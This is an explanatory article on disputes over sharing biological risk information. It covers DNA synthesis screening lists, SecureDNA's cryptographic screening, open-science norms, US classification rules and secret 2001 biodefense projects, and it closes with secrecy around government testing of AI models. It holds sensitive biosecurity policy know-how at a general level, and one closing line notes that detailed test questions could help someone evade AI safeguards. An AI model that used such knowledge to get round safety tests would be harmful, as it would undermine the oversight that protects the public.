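# How Biologists, Security Agencies and AI-Safety Researchers Disagree About Sharing Biological Risk Information

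## The communities and what divides them

Biological risk information is knowledge about pathogens, toxins and laboratory methods that could help people prevent or cause an outbreak. It includes genome sequences, experimental protocols, catalogs of dangerous genes and written assessments of how an attack might proceed. Governments have long controlled the physical materials, chiefly by licensing laboratories and regulating shipments. Information is harder to control, and in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argued that it is increasingly a greater security concern than the materials. Four communities handle this information, and each has its own habits about sharing it.

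Life scientists work in universities, companies and public health institutes. They publish by default, and their careers depend on it. Funders increasingly require them to place data in the public domain, and Lewis and colleagues observe that universities seldom grant tenure for papers a researcher chose not to publish. Some of their research is dual-use, meaning that it is intended to do good but someone could also use its results to cause harm. For example, a study of how a virus spreads may help both a vaccine developer and a weapons program. Biologists differ over how to handle such results, and a few have voluntarily withheld gene sequences.

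National-security biodefense staff work for defense, intelligence and health agencies or their contractors, and they plan for deliberate attacks. They share information on a need-to-know basis, so even a person with a security clearance sees only the information their task requires. They may have to classify a finding as soon as they make it. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a series of interviews with biosecurity experts, a person working in government said that a contractor who discovers a new vulnerability must use a guide to classify it. The same person wanted academics to have safe channels for passing on sensitive findings, but few have such channels now.

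Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and a large source of funding for work on catastrophic biological risk. The AI-safety community, which studies how advanced AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, shares many members and funders with EA. Both groups worry most about rare events that could kill a large part of humanity, and many of their members avoid discussing particular biological threats at all. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization that grew out of EA, interviewed people inside and outside the movement who disagreed sharply about this habit. One would disclose threats publicly only when absolutely necessary, while another had struggled as a newcomer even to define the problem because nobody would spell it out.

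Machine-learning developers build AI models, from general chatbots to models trained on DNA or protein sequences. Many of them learned their trade in a culture of sharing code and models freely. A model has open weights when its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Publishing the code is a separate step. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository* sorts biological AI tools by how people access them, and it lists open weights and open source as different categories. Other developers keep their weights private and sell access through their own servers, where they can refuse a request or close an account.

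These groups overlap a good deal. Steph Guerra, who described her career in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), trained as a cancer biologist, worked on biosecurity at the White House, built up the US government's capacity to test AI models for national-security vulnerabilities, and now studies AI and biology at a research institute. Alexanian, Beal and their colleagues on *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (2026) work at DNA manufacturers, defense contractors, universities and IBBIS, a Geneva organization that works between such groups. The differences described below are tendencies, and many individuals depart from them.

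### The terms of the dispute

Lewis and colleagues adopt the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The information need not be technical; an attention hazard, for example, is the risk that publicly stressing a danger will interest a malicious person in it. They give two historical cases. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons were useful and developed its own. Much later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a biological program.

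How much weight such a hazard deserves depends on the threat model, a specific account of who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. If the plausible attackers are few and highly capable, they probably know any easily discovered fact already, or soon will, so defenders lose little by publishing it. If the attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them may never discover the same fact unless it is published. Lewis and colleagues use this contrast to show that whether information is hazardous depends on who might use it. Two careful readers who picture different attackers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same paper.

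AI adds another quantity to estimate, called uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with other resources, such as the internet alone. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who can easily find and follow the textbook, but it might give much more to someone who can't, so estimates of uplift also depend on the threat model.

### Who may see the list of dangerous DNA?

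Biologists often order custom DNA from companies that make it from a sequence the customer sends. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes how his company and other responsible providers screen these orders. They compare each order with sequences associated with pathogens and toxins, and if something matches, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it. In the United States, screening began as a voluntary industry practice, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces its movement into executive and legislative action. Screening requires a list of sequences to check orders against, and someone has to decide who may read that list.

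The US government publishes the names of the pathogens and toxins it regulates, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) refers DNA providers to those names in its guidance. HHS also advises that people without a legitimate purpose should not obtain genetic material that could contribute to disease or toxicity, even when it comes from an unlisted organism. So the disagreement is mostly about information beyond the published names, such as which genes make an organism dangerous, how they do so, and what else deserves the same caution.

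**A public database.** Diggans and Leproust, both of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, argued for wide access in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019). They proposed a database of dangerous sequences and how they cause harm. They favored "public dissemination" of this knowledge because a need-to-know rule limits how many people can work on predicting risk. Short of publication, they wanted providers in every country to have the database, or at least a screening service that draws on it. Their model was the public catalog of software flaws, which programmers use to build better defenses. They conceded that a vaccine costs far more than a software patch, but replied that a flat list of genes does not explain how to use them to cause harm.

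Life scientists would gain most from publication. They could look up an organism before ordering, see why a company had stopped a request, and challenge an entry that the evidence does not support. They might fear that a label would bring new restrictions on an organism they had studied for years. Machine-learning developers would gain training data for models that estimate risk, a use Diggans and Leproust had in mind, but they would also face suspicion that the same data could teach a model something harmful. For security staff, a public list would spread uniform screening abroad without requiring any clearances, but it would also give hostile governments an organized summary of what specialists know. Effective altruists would value the wider screening too, but nobody can take back a published entry, and a public ranking of dangers is itself an attention hazard.

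**A database for DNA providers only.** The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, already maintains a database of regulated pathogens that its members use to screen orders. A related argument is over how openly to share test sets, the collections of sequences used to check whether a screening program works. In November 2022 a workshop brought together DNA providers, regulators, pathogen experts and biodefense specialists. Its *Workshop Report* (2022) recommended managing information hazards while making test resources as public as possible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) made a baseline test set openly available for download. Alexanian and colleagues license their much larger collection, about 1.1 million sequences, only to qualified organizations, partly to limit information hazards.

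Security staff and effective altruists can accept this arrangement more easily because every recipient is identified and has agreed to terms. They still have to worry about leaks, since each new company that receives the list could leak it, and DNA providers operate in countries whose governments distrust one another. In comments that HHS published on an earlier draft of its guidance, a non-governmental organization objected to storing the database on DNA-making machines because an adversary could then read it. Life scientists would get better screening and fewer mistaken delays, though a biologist outside the industry could not tell whether a refusal reflected a real hazard or an error in the list. Machine-learning developers at established screening companies would have the data they need, but an outsider with a better method would have to qualify for access first.

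One of the 80,000 Hours interviewees said that companies assessing a DNA order can ask the government for information, but officials share only some of the sequences they believe to be dangerous. The interviewee thought it made no sense to treat the people who screen orders before a digital sequence becomes physical DNA as untrusted outsiders. This is one anonymous account, but it fits the need-to-know rule, under which a commercial screener without a clearance is an outsider.

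Security staff benefit because nobody learns which threats the government knows about or how it found out. But the secrecy also directly hinders their work, because a company cannot recognize a threat that nobody has told it to look for. Effective altruists would see fewer dangerous details in circulation but could not judge whether the officials' list is any good. Life scientists keep their freedom to work on whatever is not openly controlled, but they risk running into a rule they could not have known about. According to SecureDNA's *Challenge* page, legitimate scientists may be studying a hazardous sequence without realizing its potential for misuse. Machine-learning developers are not responsible for guarding the list, but those who want a model to refuse dangerous requests must guess where officials would draw the line.

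American policy has recently moved the list closer to government. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a White House policy of November 5, 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy DNA from certified suppliers, and takes full effect in October 2027. NIST will maintain the list and the algorithm that identify sequences of concern. It will also red-team the screening programs, deliberately testing them for ways they could fail. NIST is a civilian agency that publishes a great deal, so its control of the list won't necessarily lead to the kind of withholding the interviewee described.

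**Cryptographic screening.** *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio that seem to conflict. It calls for "strategic ambiguity", so that a would-be attacker cannot predict how a given company would treat an order, and for DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain. SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a foundation in Basel, is meant to provide both secrecy and convenience. It hides the list of hazardous sequences from the DNA company and the order from the people who keep the list.

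*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) describes a database for screening DNA orders. Scientists and regulators choose the controlled sequences, and software cuts each one into short overlapping windows of fixed length. The software adds variants that would probably still function, then removes every window that also occurs in a set drawn from harmless DNA. A match therefore means that an order contains a window found in the controlled sequences or their variants but not in any known harmless sequence.

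The company also cuts each order into windows. It must then compare them with the database's windows, though neither side will show its collection to the other. Comparing plain hashes, which are fingerprints that a one-way function computes from each window, would not keep the collections secret. The windows are so short that either side could hash every possible one and look up the originals. Mixing a secret key κ into the hash would keep outsiders from doing this, but if the company and the database both held the key, each could still recover the other's data.

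SecureDNA gives the key, κ, to separate computers called keyservers. To hide a window's value m from the keyserver, the company disguises it with a random number r. In simplified arithmetic, the company sends r × m, the keyserver returns κ × r × m, and the company divides by r to get κ × m. (With ordinary numbers, the company could then divide by m to recover κ, but the real system uses elliptic curves, which prevent this.) The database stores its own windows in the same keyed form, so the two can be compared directly. If nothing matches, the database operator learns the length of the order and possibly whether it shares windows with other orders. If something matches, the operator also learns which listed windows the order contains. The company receives the verdict and a signed, timestamped proof that it screened the order.

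Anyone who held the whole key could uncover both the list and the orders, so the system splits it into shares held by five keyservers in different regions. Three of them must cooperate to compute a hash, and the system replaces the shares every week or two. A laboratory with permission to work on a controlled organism can attach an exemption token, a digital certificate signed by its biosafety officer, to its order. The system then lets the approved sequences through and notifies the responsible people at the institution. Baum and colleagues, who developed the system, tested it on more than 67 million nucleotides of past orders from the United States, Europe and China. They report that it would have recommended refusing 0.272 percent of the genes ordered, and that thirty of those refusals, about one per 5,000 genes ordered, were false alarms.

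Under this arrangement, life scientists get fast answers and keep their unpublished designs private. Security staff could screen for a threat without publicly acknowledging it, but they would have to trust a foundation and keyservers that they do not control. Effective altruists nearly get the screening without disclosure that they want, but they still fear that the key could be stolen. Machine-learning developers can inspect the open-source program that companies run, but they get no data to learn from.

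Encrypting the list does not make it correct, and this is life scientists' strongest reason for unease. Alexanian and colleagues ran their test collection through four screening programs, which agreed on 80.5 percent of the sequences. Members of their consortium then spent 11 months debating the disagreements through formal proposals that had to cite published science, and reduced the number of disputed controlled-virus sequences by 44.3 percent. They could do this because they could read the entries, but a biologist who sees only the word "denied" cannot show that an entry is mistaken.

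## Why life scientists share data and methods openly

Biologists publish their results partly so that others can check them. Other laboratories have to take a team's conclusion on trust unless the team also releases its sequences, code and protocol. With these, those laboratories can rerun the calculation, repeat the experiment, or notice that someone mixed up two samples. Such mistakes are harmful in infectious-disease research because health agencies rely on shared sequences to choose vaccine strains and design diagnostic tests.

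Openness also helps scientists to whom nobody would have thought to send the data. *Seeking Security* (2004), a National Research Council study of whether to restrict pathogen genomes, argued that there is no obvious way to predict which scientists will benefit from which data. For example, someone studying a harmless soil bacterium might compare it with a related species that kills and find out why that species is deadly. This is an objection to the need-to-know rule, which requires an official to decide in advance who needs the information.

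Delay in sharing data does the most damage during an outbreak. In January 2020 Chinese scientists and a colleague in Australia posted the first genome of the new coronavirus on a public website, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. Neither Moderna nor the many laboratories developing tests had to apply for access to the genome.

Individual scientists gain from sharing too, because colleagues cite the people whose data they use, and a dated public record shows who made a discovery first. Another argument is that sharing is fairer to laboratories in poorer countries that can't afford journal subscriptions and have no contacts at rich universities, because they can search an open database for free.

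### From a norm to a set of rules

The sociologist Robert Merton described this ethic in a 1942 essay, arguing that scientists treat findings as common property and that a discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition. He also described "organized skepticism", the habit of suspending judgment until colleagues have examined the evidence. The two norms support each other, since colleagues can't examine what a discoverer keeps secret. Merton was describing an ideal, and scientists have always hidden some things from their rivals. Institutions reduced this secrecy by making disclosure a condition of funding and publication.

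Genomics went furthest in sharing data openly. In 1996, leaders of the publicly funded Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed that their laboratories would put sequences longer than 1,000 DNA letters into public databases, preferably within 24 hours. Under these Bermuda Principles, the laboratories released data long before publishing papers about it, so they could not keep a head start over other researchers. By 2004, according to the National Research Council, most scientific journals required authors to deposit genome data before publication, and anyone could search the main databases free and anonymously. The US government also required public release of data from the research it funded, with rare exceptions for classified material.

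Funders have since extended these requirements well beyond genomes. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* (Minari, Yoshizawa and Shinomiya, 2020) lists the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the European Union's Horizon Europe program among the funders that mandate open access to papers and data sharing. Since 2023, NIH has asked applicants whose research will generate scientific data to submit a plan for managing and sharing it. Preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review, removed another delay, and biologists relied on them heavily during the COVID-19 pandemic.

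### What GISAID's users agree to

GISAID, a leading database for influenza and coronavirus genomes, is not open in the Bermuda sense, because of a dispute about fairness. Early in 2007 Indonesia announced that it had stopped sending samples of H5N1 avian influenza to the World Health Organization's laboratories. A foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine, and Indonesians feared they would not be able to afford it. Scientists in poorer countries also complained that if they promptly posted a sequence in a public database, a better-equipped laboratory abroad could analyze it and publish first.

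GISAID, which opened its database in 2008, offered contributors some protection. Users register under their own names and sign an agreement to credit the laboratories that collected and sequenced the samples, to try to collaborate with them, and not to pass the data to anyone who hasn't signed. Contributors have deposited more than 15 million coronavirus genomes on these terms.

In return, scientists who use GISAID can't republish the sequences beside their analysis, so a reader who wants to check the work has to register as well. In 2021 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter urging colleagues to put coronavirus genomes in unrestricted databases. GISAID also decides who has broken its terms. In 2023 it briefly suspended the accounts of an international team that had analyzed Chinese sequences from the Wuhan market, though the team denied any breach.

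None of these conditions is a security measure. Smith and Sandbrink (2022) point out in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* that GISAID's access agreement does not mention the purpose of a user's research. So GISAID is good evidence that biologists will accept registration when it protects their credit, but it is little help in judging whether registration would stop an attacker.

### The 2004 study of pathogen genomes

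The National Research Council, which ran studies for the US National Academies, had considered registering users of genome databases for security purposes and rejected the idea. After the anthrax letters of 2001, officials from several federal agencies wondered whether to keep releasing the genomes of likely bioterrorism agents. The complete genomes of more than 100 microbial pathogens, including those that cause smallpox and plague, were already online. Four agencies, including NIH and the Central Intelligence Agency, paid for a study by a Council committee, which held a workshop in Washington in October 2003 with about 40 scientists and policy experts. The committee considered classifying the data, releasing them only to approved people, registering every user, and leaving the databases as they were.

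The committee recommended leaving access to genome databases unchanged, partly for practical reasons. A genome file is only a few megabytes, and companies and research centers around the world had already downloaded copies. Anyone an American database turned away could try a foreign one. Many workshop participants had at first thought that requiring users to register was a reasonable compromise, but the committee concluded that a determined attacker would get around it. Honest users would worry that a rival might learn from the records what they were working on.

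The committee also doubted that the sequences were especially dangerous. A malicious person would need sophisticated skills to exploit one, and it is difficult to find out which genetic change makes a pathogen more virulent. Officials also could not separate the dangerous data from the rest, because sequences from harmless relatives, or from the animals and people a pathogen infects, could also help someone modify it. Withholding a genome would not prevent an attack with a natural strain.

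On these grounds the committee called the choice between security and openness "a false dichotomy" and concluded that open access would increase biosecurity "by a substantial margin", though it did not quantify the margin. It accepted that some secrecy was reasonable, such as the government's classification of certain short sequences that environmental sensors use to detect pathogens, which was meant to prevent anyone from engineering a pathogen to evade the sensors. The committee also conceded that data on some engineered organisms could help a terrorist, but it thought that people should object before the experiment, and that regulators should not restrict the genome data once a journal had published the work.

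The sponsors had asked for the perspective of working biologists, which security officials would then combine with their own knowledge. *Seeking Security* is therefore best read as the life scientists' position. The committee also wanted scientists and security experts to meet regularly in case new developments called for restrictions.

One of the experts whom 80,000 Hours interviewed mistakenly attributes this conclusion to the Fink report of 2004. The Fink report, named after its committee's chair, Gerald Fink, is a separate National Academies study of how to review risky experiments, published in October 2003. The recommendation on genome data comes from *Seeking Security*. Open Access News reported its release on September 9, 2004, in *OA to genome data outweighs risk* (2004). The error does not affect the expert's argument that the benefits no longer outweigh the risk now that DNA synthesis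 is more accessible. The expert saw no obvious way to recall the smallpox sequences already online, but thought scientists could decline to publicize those of new potential pandemic pathogens.

### The case for restricting a dangerous subset

Smith and Sandbrink, who both worked at Oxford, agree that openness in most biological research improves defenses against disease. They worry about a small part of that research, chiefly the engineering of viruses, where shared code, data and protocols could be misused. Open code may let someone do on a computer what used to take laboratory work and expertise. Their example is a published machine-learning model for redesigning an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. Open data on the effects of thousands of mutations in a virus helps vaccine designers, but could also guide someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. A very detailed protocol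 may make up for some of the tacit knowledge, or practical skill learned by doing, that an unqualified person lacks.

This seriously challenges the 2004 reasoning. The National Research Council was reassured by how hard it is to discover which genetic changes matter, but these datasets and models are meant to make that easier. Smith and Sandbrink do not estimate how much easier, or for whom, so readers still need their own threat model.

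Smith and Sandbrink also worry that preprints bypass journal editors, who sometimes catch a problem. In one analysis they cite, 68 percent of preprint servers screened papers in some way before posting them. They read the public policies of three large servers and found that bioRxiv and medRxiv reported screening for dangerous material, but arXiv, which also accepts quantitative biology papers, did not. They knew of at least one paper that bioRxiv declined over public-health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv.

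Most of the remedies Smith and Sandbrink propose are forms of restricted sharing. In an access-controlled repository, a researcher deposits a dataset and publishes a description that others can find and cite. Peer reviewers can see the data, and other scientists apply for access. British researchers already use patient records this way through the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which screens applicants and their research plans. With "code only access", a scientist submits a program to run on the data but never sees the data directly. For models and software, they suggest an application programming interface (API), which lets people send requests to a program without holding a copy of it, so that its operator can block harmful uses. Where even this is too risky, a team might release simulated data or a redacted version.

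Smith and Sandbrink would prefer to catch dangerous projects before they begin. Some journals offer "registered reports", in which reviewers assess the introduction and methods before the work starts and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result. A biosecurity specialist could join that review while the researchers can still change the design. Smith and Sandbrink acknowledge a weakness: the format suits studies that test a stated hypothesis, but worrying research is more often exploratory.

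Smith and Sandbrink both had funding from effective altruist (EA) sources. Smith received support from the Long-Term Future Fund, part of Effective Altruism Funds, although Britain's National Institute for Health Research paid for his postdoctoral post. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EA causes, paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research. Both men state that the funders had no role in the paper. The funding suggests that EA money helped bring this question to biologists' attention, but it doesn't count against their arguments, which anyone can check.

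Cadwallader, Haldar and colleagues (2023), staff and editors of a journal devoted to dangerous microbes, argue for more openness in *Open Science at PLOS Pathogens*. They say pathogen researchers have both driven open science and benefited from it, because it makes research faster and more trustworthy. Controlled access would give up some of that benefit, and Smith and Sandbrink acknowledge its drawbacks. Researchers have criticized the process for getting access to dbGaP, an existing controlled database of human genetic data, as needlessly difficult. Gatekeepers who judge applicants by their institution's track record may shut out scientists in poorer countries. A researcher with fabricated data could invent a security concern to avoid scrutiny, so someone independent would have to inspect whatever stays private.

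The 2004 committee's point about copies is also an answer, and a decisive one for anything already online, but it is much weaker for a new dataset that has never left a controlled repository. Whether anyone can identify the dangerous subset beforehand remains in dispute. The committee tried sorting genome data into categories and found that this did little to identify risk. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* agrees with Smith and Sandbrink. It proposes tiered access to high-risk datasets, with a record of who used them, and delays or redactions where the foreseeable harm of publishing a method exceeds the benefit. Much the same problem now arises over which pathogen data developers may use to train biological AI models.

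### What life scientists say about the risk

In 2007 the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) surveyed American life scientists about dual-use research. They emailed 10,000 of AAAS's life-science members between August and October, and 1,570 (15.7 percent) completed the questionnaire. The National Research Council warned against generalizing the results to all life scientists, because most members had given no email address and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

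The National Academies' 2009 report *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* shows that these respondents recognized the danger. On average, they put the chance of a bioterrorist attack somewhere in the world within five years at 51 percent. Their average estimate of the chance that dual-use research would help someone carry out an attack was 28 percent, but their answers varied widely. The median was 10 percent, and 50 percent was one of the three most common answers. Forty percent thought journal articles contained enough information for someone with college-level training to make a harmful agent.

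Respondents were much less willing to restrict information. About 90 percent agreed that lead researchers should assess their own work for dual-use potential, and 82 percent wanted professional societies to have codes of conduct, but only 26 percent wanted more federal oversight. The survey listed seven possible restrictions, and none won a majority. Almost half of respondents favored tighter control of dangerous organisms and toxins, the most popular option, while limits on publication were among the least popular. Respondents who thought journals could help an attacker were only slightly more likely to favor restricting them (the correlation was 0.16). This suggests that telling biologists more about the danger would not by itself persuade them to publish less, although, as the National Academies noted, they may have doubted that the measures would work.

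Fifteen percent of respondents, 260 people, said they had already changed their research or how they talked about it because they were concerned about misuse, though no rule required them to. The most common change was to limit conversations, which 9 percent had done, while only 1 percent had decided against submitting a manuscript. These results surprised most of the committee. At a biosecurity forum in Budapest the following year, 43 of 59 attendees guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had taken such steps.

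A newer, smaller survey covers daily practice in more detail. For *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed researchers at one leading American university in early 2022. They contacted 347 people, received 183 responses, and kept 127 after removing those who had rushed or failed attention checks. They asked participants how often a typical scientist in the field should consider a given risk, then how often they considered it themselves. Each person answered about only one kind of risk, so the groups are very small. On the risk of releasing harmful information, four of six faculty members met their own standard, but only four of 22 students, postdoctoral researchers and staff did.

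The most common answer from these junior researchers was that they had never considered that risk in their own laboratory. This may be partly because most participants worked with relatively low-risk organisms. Yet 93 percent of those asked agreed at least slightly that considering the risk was unofficially their responsibility. Only 7 percent had received any training in it, while 70 percent had received training in laboratory accidents. Most participants thought career pressures either discouraged scientists from considering risks or made no difference.

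## Why security agencies restrict biological threat information

Security agencies assume that hostile governments and terrorists read the scientific literature, partly because the agencies read it themselves. In late 1997, Russian scientists published an article reporting that an anthrax strain they had modified resisted Russia's own vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate American soldiers against anthrax. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, a New York Times article (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), reports that American officials repeatedly asked Russia for a sample, never received one, and then planned to recreate the strain and test their vaccine against it. The Russians said their experiments were peaceful, but their article redirected another country's military research. A government planning an attack could use American papers in the same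 way.

The reasoning applies more strongly to gaps in a country's defenses. An attacker who learns that a vaccine fails against a certain strain can choose that strain, and the defenders may need years to develop a better vaccine. Many security officials in the Clinton and Bush administrations opposed international inspections of biodefense laboratories, arguing that they would give adversaries a "road map" to the country's most serious vulnerabilities. Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, stated the general view at the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001) on September 4: "The less information we give them about it, the better."

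Officials also have to protect the people who supply their information. If an agency announced that a foreign laboratory was growing a dangerous pathogen, the laboratory's director might work out who had told the agency. Officials withhold other information for diplomatic reasons. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours said that people usually avoid accusing a country of having a biological weapons program because they want to work with that country later.

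Another interviewee thought that publicizing a weakness gives capable adversaries little help, since they can read the literature anyway, and may push a government to fix it. This is a good argument for discussing dangers that any specialist could find in a library, but a much weaker one for discussing the results of a government's own tests, which adversaries can't look up.

### How a finding becomes classified

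Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009 and which appears on the White House's *21st Century Government* page, sets the rules for classifying information in the United States. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may make an "original classification" decision, which declares information secret for the first time. They may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it, and only if it falls into a listed category, such as intelligence sources, weapons of mass destruction, or vulnerabilities in systems that matter to national security.

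Finally, the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". An official with significant doubt about whether to classify something is supposed to leave it unclassified. However, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something new. This matters in biology because a review article can combine scattered results into something more useful to an attacker than any single result.

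To read classified information, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that the person is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information. For exceptionally vulnerable information, a few senior officials can create a special access program, which is open only to a small group, and even a Top Secret clearance does not admit someone to it. In the most sensitive cases, an agency head can limit the access of the government's classification watchdog to its director.

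Most people who mark documents as classified have no authority to decide what information should be classified. They classify "derivatively", by copying the markings from an existing classified document or by following a classification guide, which lists the kinds of information that an official has already decided to protect. *§ 117.13 Classification*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the agency to give contractors this guidance with a classified contract.

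A guide can therefore cover facts that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose a company is testing an airborne-pathogen detector for the government, and the project's guide lists any specific weakness in the detector as Secret. Any such weakness an engineer finds is already Secret, because an official decided this when approving the guide. The engineer only applies the marking. In a deliberately absurd example, the government employee whom 80,000 Hours interviewed said that a contractor who worked out how to kill a million people with a paperclip might find that the idea was "automatically secret".

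If a contractor makes a discovery outside a classified contract and thinks it may need to be classified, the contractor marks it "classification determination pending", protects it as if it were already classified, and sends it to the relevant agency.

A university biologist who made the same discovery would probably have no guide to consult. If a federal grant paid for the work, the executive order requires a biologist who believes the finding needs classification to protect it and promptly send it to an agency, which has 30 days to decide. But the biologist has to recognize the problem without help and may have no secure place to keep the finding. A biologist without a clearance may never learn what the agency did about it.

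The government generally can't classify the work of a biologist it doesn't fund, because it doesn't own or control that information and nobody produced it for the government. The Department of Energy may classify some nuclear information that private individuals generate, but no equivalent law covers pathogens.

### The 1985 rule for university research

The sharp line between classified and open research dates from a Cold War argument about Soviet spying. American officials worried that Eastern Bloc intelligence services were collecting technology from universities. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study found that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open publication.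 According to LSUHSC, a health-sciences university in Louisiana, the presidents of several major research universities argued that the government should classify any information it had a legitimate need to protect.

President Reagan adopted that approach in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The products of this research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, agencies must classify it. They must consider whether to classify a project before funding it and review it periodically afterward. They may not otherwise restrict how researchers conduct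 or report the work, unless a statute provides for it.

Biologists treat this as a settlement because it protects them from informal pressure. A scientist can learn before accepting a grant whether the results will be publishable, and can recruit students and foreign colleagues accordingly. The government can still keep secrets, but an official has to make a formal decision and justify it. The 1985 *Physics Today* editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone for which scientists had "fought hard". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a critique from the same period, also reported relief among academics but warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole for further controls.

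The Pentagon reaffirmed the policy to the military services in *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008). Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated 2025), a guide for the university's researchers, still uses the 1985 definition.

NSDD-189 works best when officials can foresee what a project will produce. But a worrying biological result may turn up halfway through an ordinary grant, in a laboratory with no secure rooms and several foreign students. The agency can then classify work that many people have already seen, or leave the scientists free to publish it. The directive does not provide for the access-controlled repositories that Smith and Sandbrink favor. Scientists may adopt them voluntarily, but an agency would need a statute to impose them on unclassified fundamental research.

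### Three secret projects

Classified biodefense work became a public controversy on September 4, 2001, when Miller and colleagues revealed three American projects. In the first, called Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had built and tested a model of a small Soviet-designed germ bomb that it feared was for sale on the international market. The model lacked a fuse and other parts it needed to work. In the second, Pentagon experts had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see how easily terrorists could do the same. Both projects used harmless substitutes for real germs. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency had taken over the plan to recreate the Russian anthrax strain, as part of a program called Project Jefferson.

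The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty, bans germ weapons but allows countries to keep germs for protective purposes, so the legality of a laboratory's anthrax depends on why the laboratory has it. In *Biological Threat Assessment*, Tucker explained why some legal scholars thought Clear Vision broke the treaty. They argued that this test of purpose applies only to germs and that the treaty bans weapons and delivery equipment outright, so a defensive motive could not excuse building a bomb. A State Department official had made much the same argument inside the government. While the project was under way, a review led by a White House lawyer found it legal, but officials who debated the question again afterward could not agree.

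Secrecy made it harder to tell what a program was for. Tucker argued that because governments cannot observe one another's intentions, cautious ones judge a foreign program by what it could do. If they discover that the United States has secretly built a model germ bomb, they may assume the worst and start similar work, which then alarms the United States. Political scientists call this cycle a security dilemma.

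The United States had also left the projects out of the annual declarations that treaty members make to reassure one another, although it had long presented its own declarations as the standard for other countries. Tucker wrote that if Iran had secretly done the same work, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of violating the treaty. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the research "foolish, but not illegal". He thought the government should have done it openly so that scientists and the public could examine it.

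The government replied that the work was defensive and legal. White House spokesman Ari Fleischer said it fully complied with international agreements (RFE/RL, 2001). Clarke said that lawyers, other agencies and Congress had scrutinized the program, and that the treaty allows small quantities of an agent for defensive study. She added that nobody in the United States had yet made the modified anthrax, and that the government had classified details of Project Jefferson's work but never its existence.

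Other accounts contradict parts of this reply. Former senior Clinton officials told Miller and colleagues that the White House had not known the full scope of the projects, that the Pentagon had not reported its germ factory to the White House, and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the programs. Tucker wrote that Congress did not know the agencies had exceeded limits the White House set on defensive research in 1975, but a CIA spokesman said the agency had briefed the appropriate congressional committees. Clarke also denied that the administration had recently rejected an inspection system for the treaty partly to keep the projects confidential, but she then listed the exposure of biodefense capabilities among its objections to that system.

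Clarke told a reporter that she did not think the disclosed details had harmed the program. Her answer weakens the case for keeping such projects entirely secret, but not the case for withholding their technical details, because the newspaper had described the work only in general terms. Tucker proposed declaring every project, including the classified ones, while withholding details that could help an attacker.

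The critics' prediction about foreign governments has less evidence. Brugger reported in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that European governments stayed silent, though one European official feared that other countries would find it easier to pass off their own activities as biodefense. The September 11 attacks came a week after the disclosures and may have softened the response. The security dilemma is a plausible mechanism, but Tucker did not identify any country that had begun a weapons program because of the American projects.

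### Secrecy about AI tests

The same argument over what to disclose now extends to AI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished its framework for testing the models by early August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results. Some of the testing may be classified, since NIST (2026) announced in May that its agreements with AI developers support work in classified environments.

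The security case for restricting the test results is stronger than the case for restricting the framework. An attacker could learn which model to try from a report that a particular model had helped testers with a dangerous task. A general account of what the government tests for and what counts as failing would reveal much less, although a detailed list of test questions might help someone evade the safeguards.

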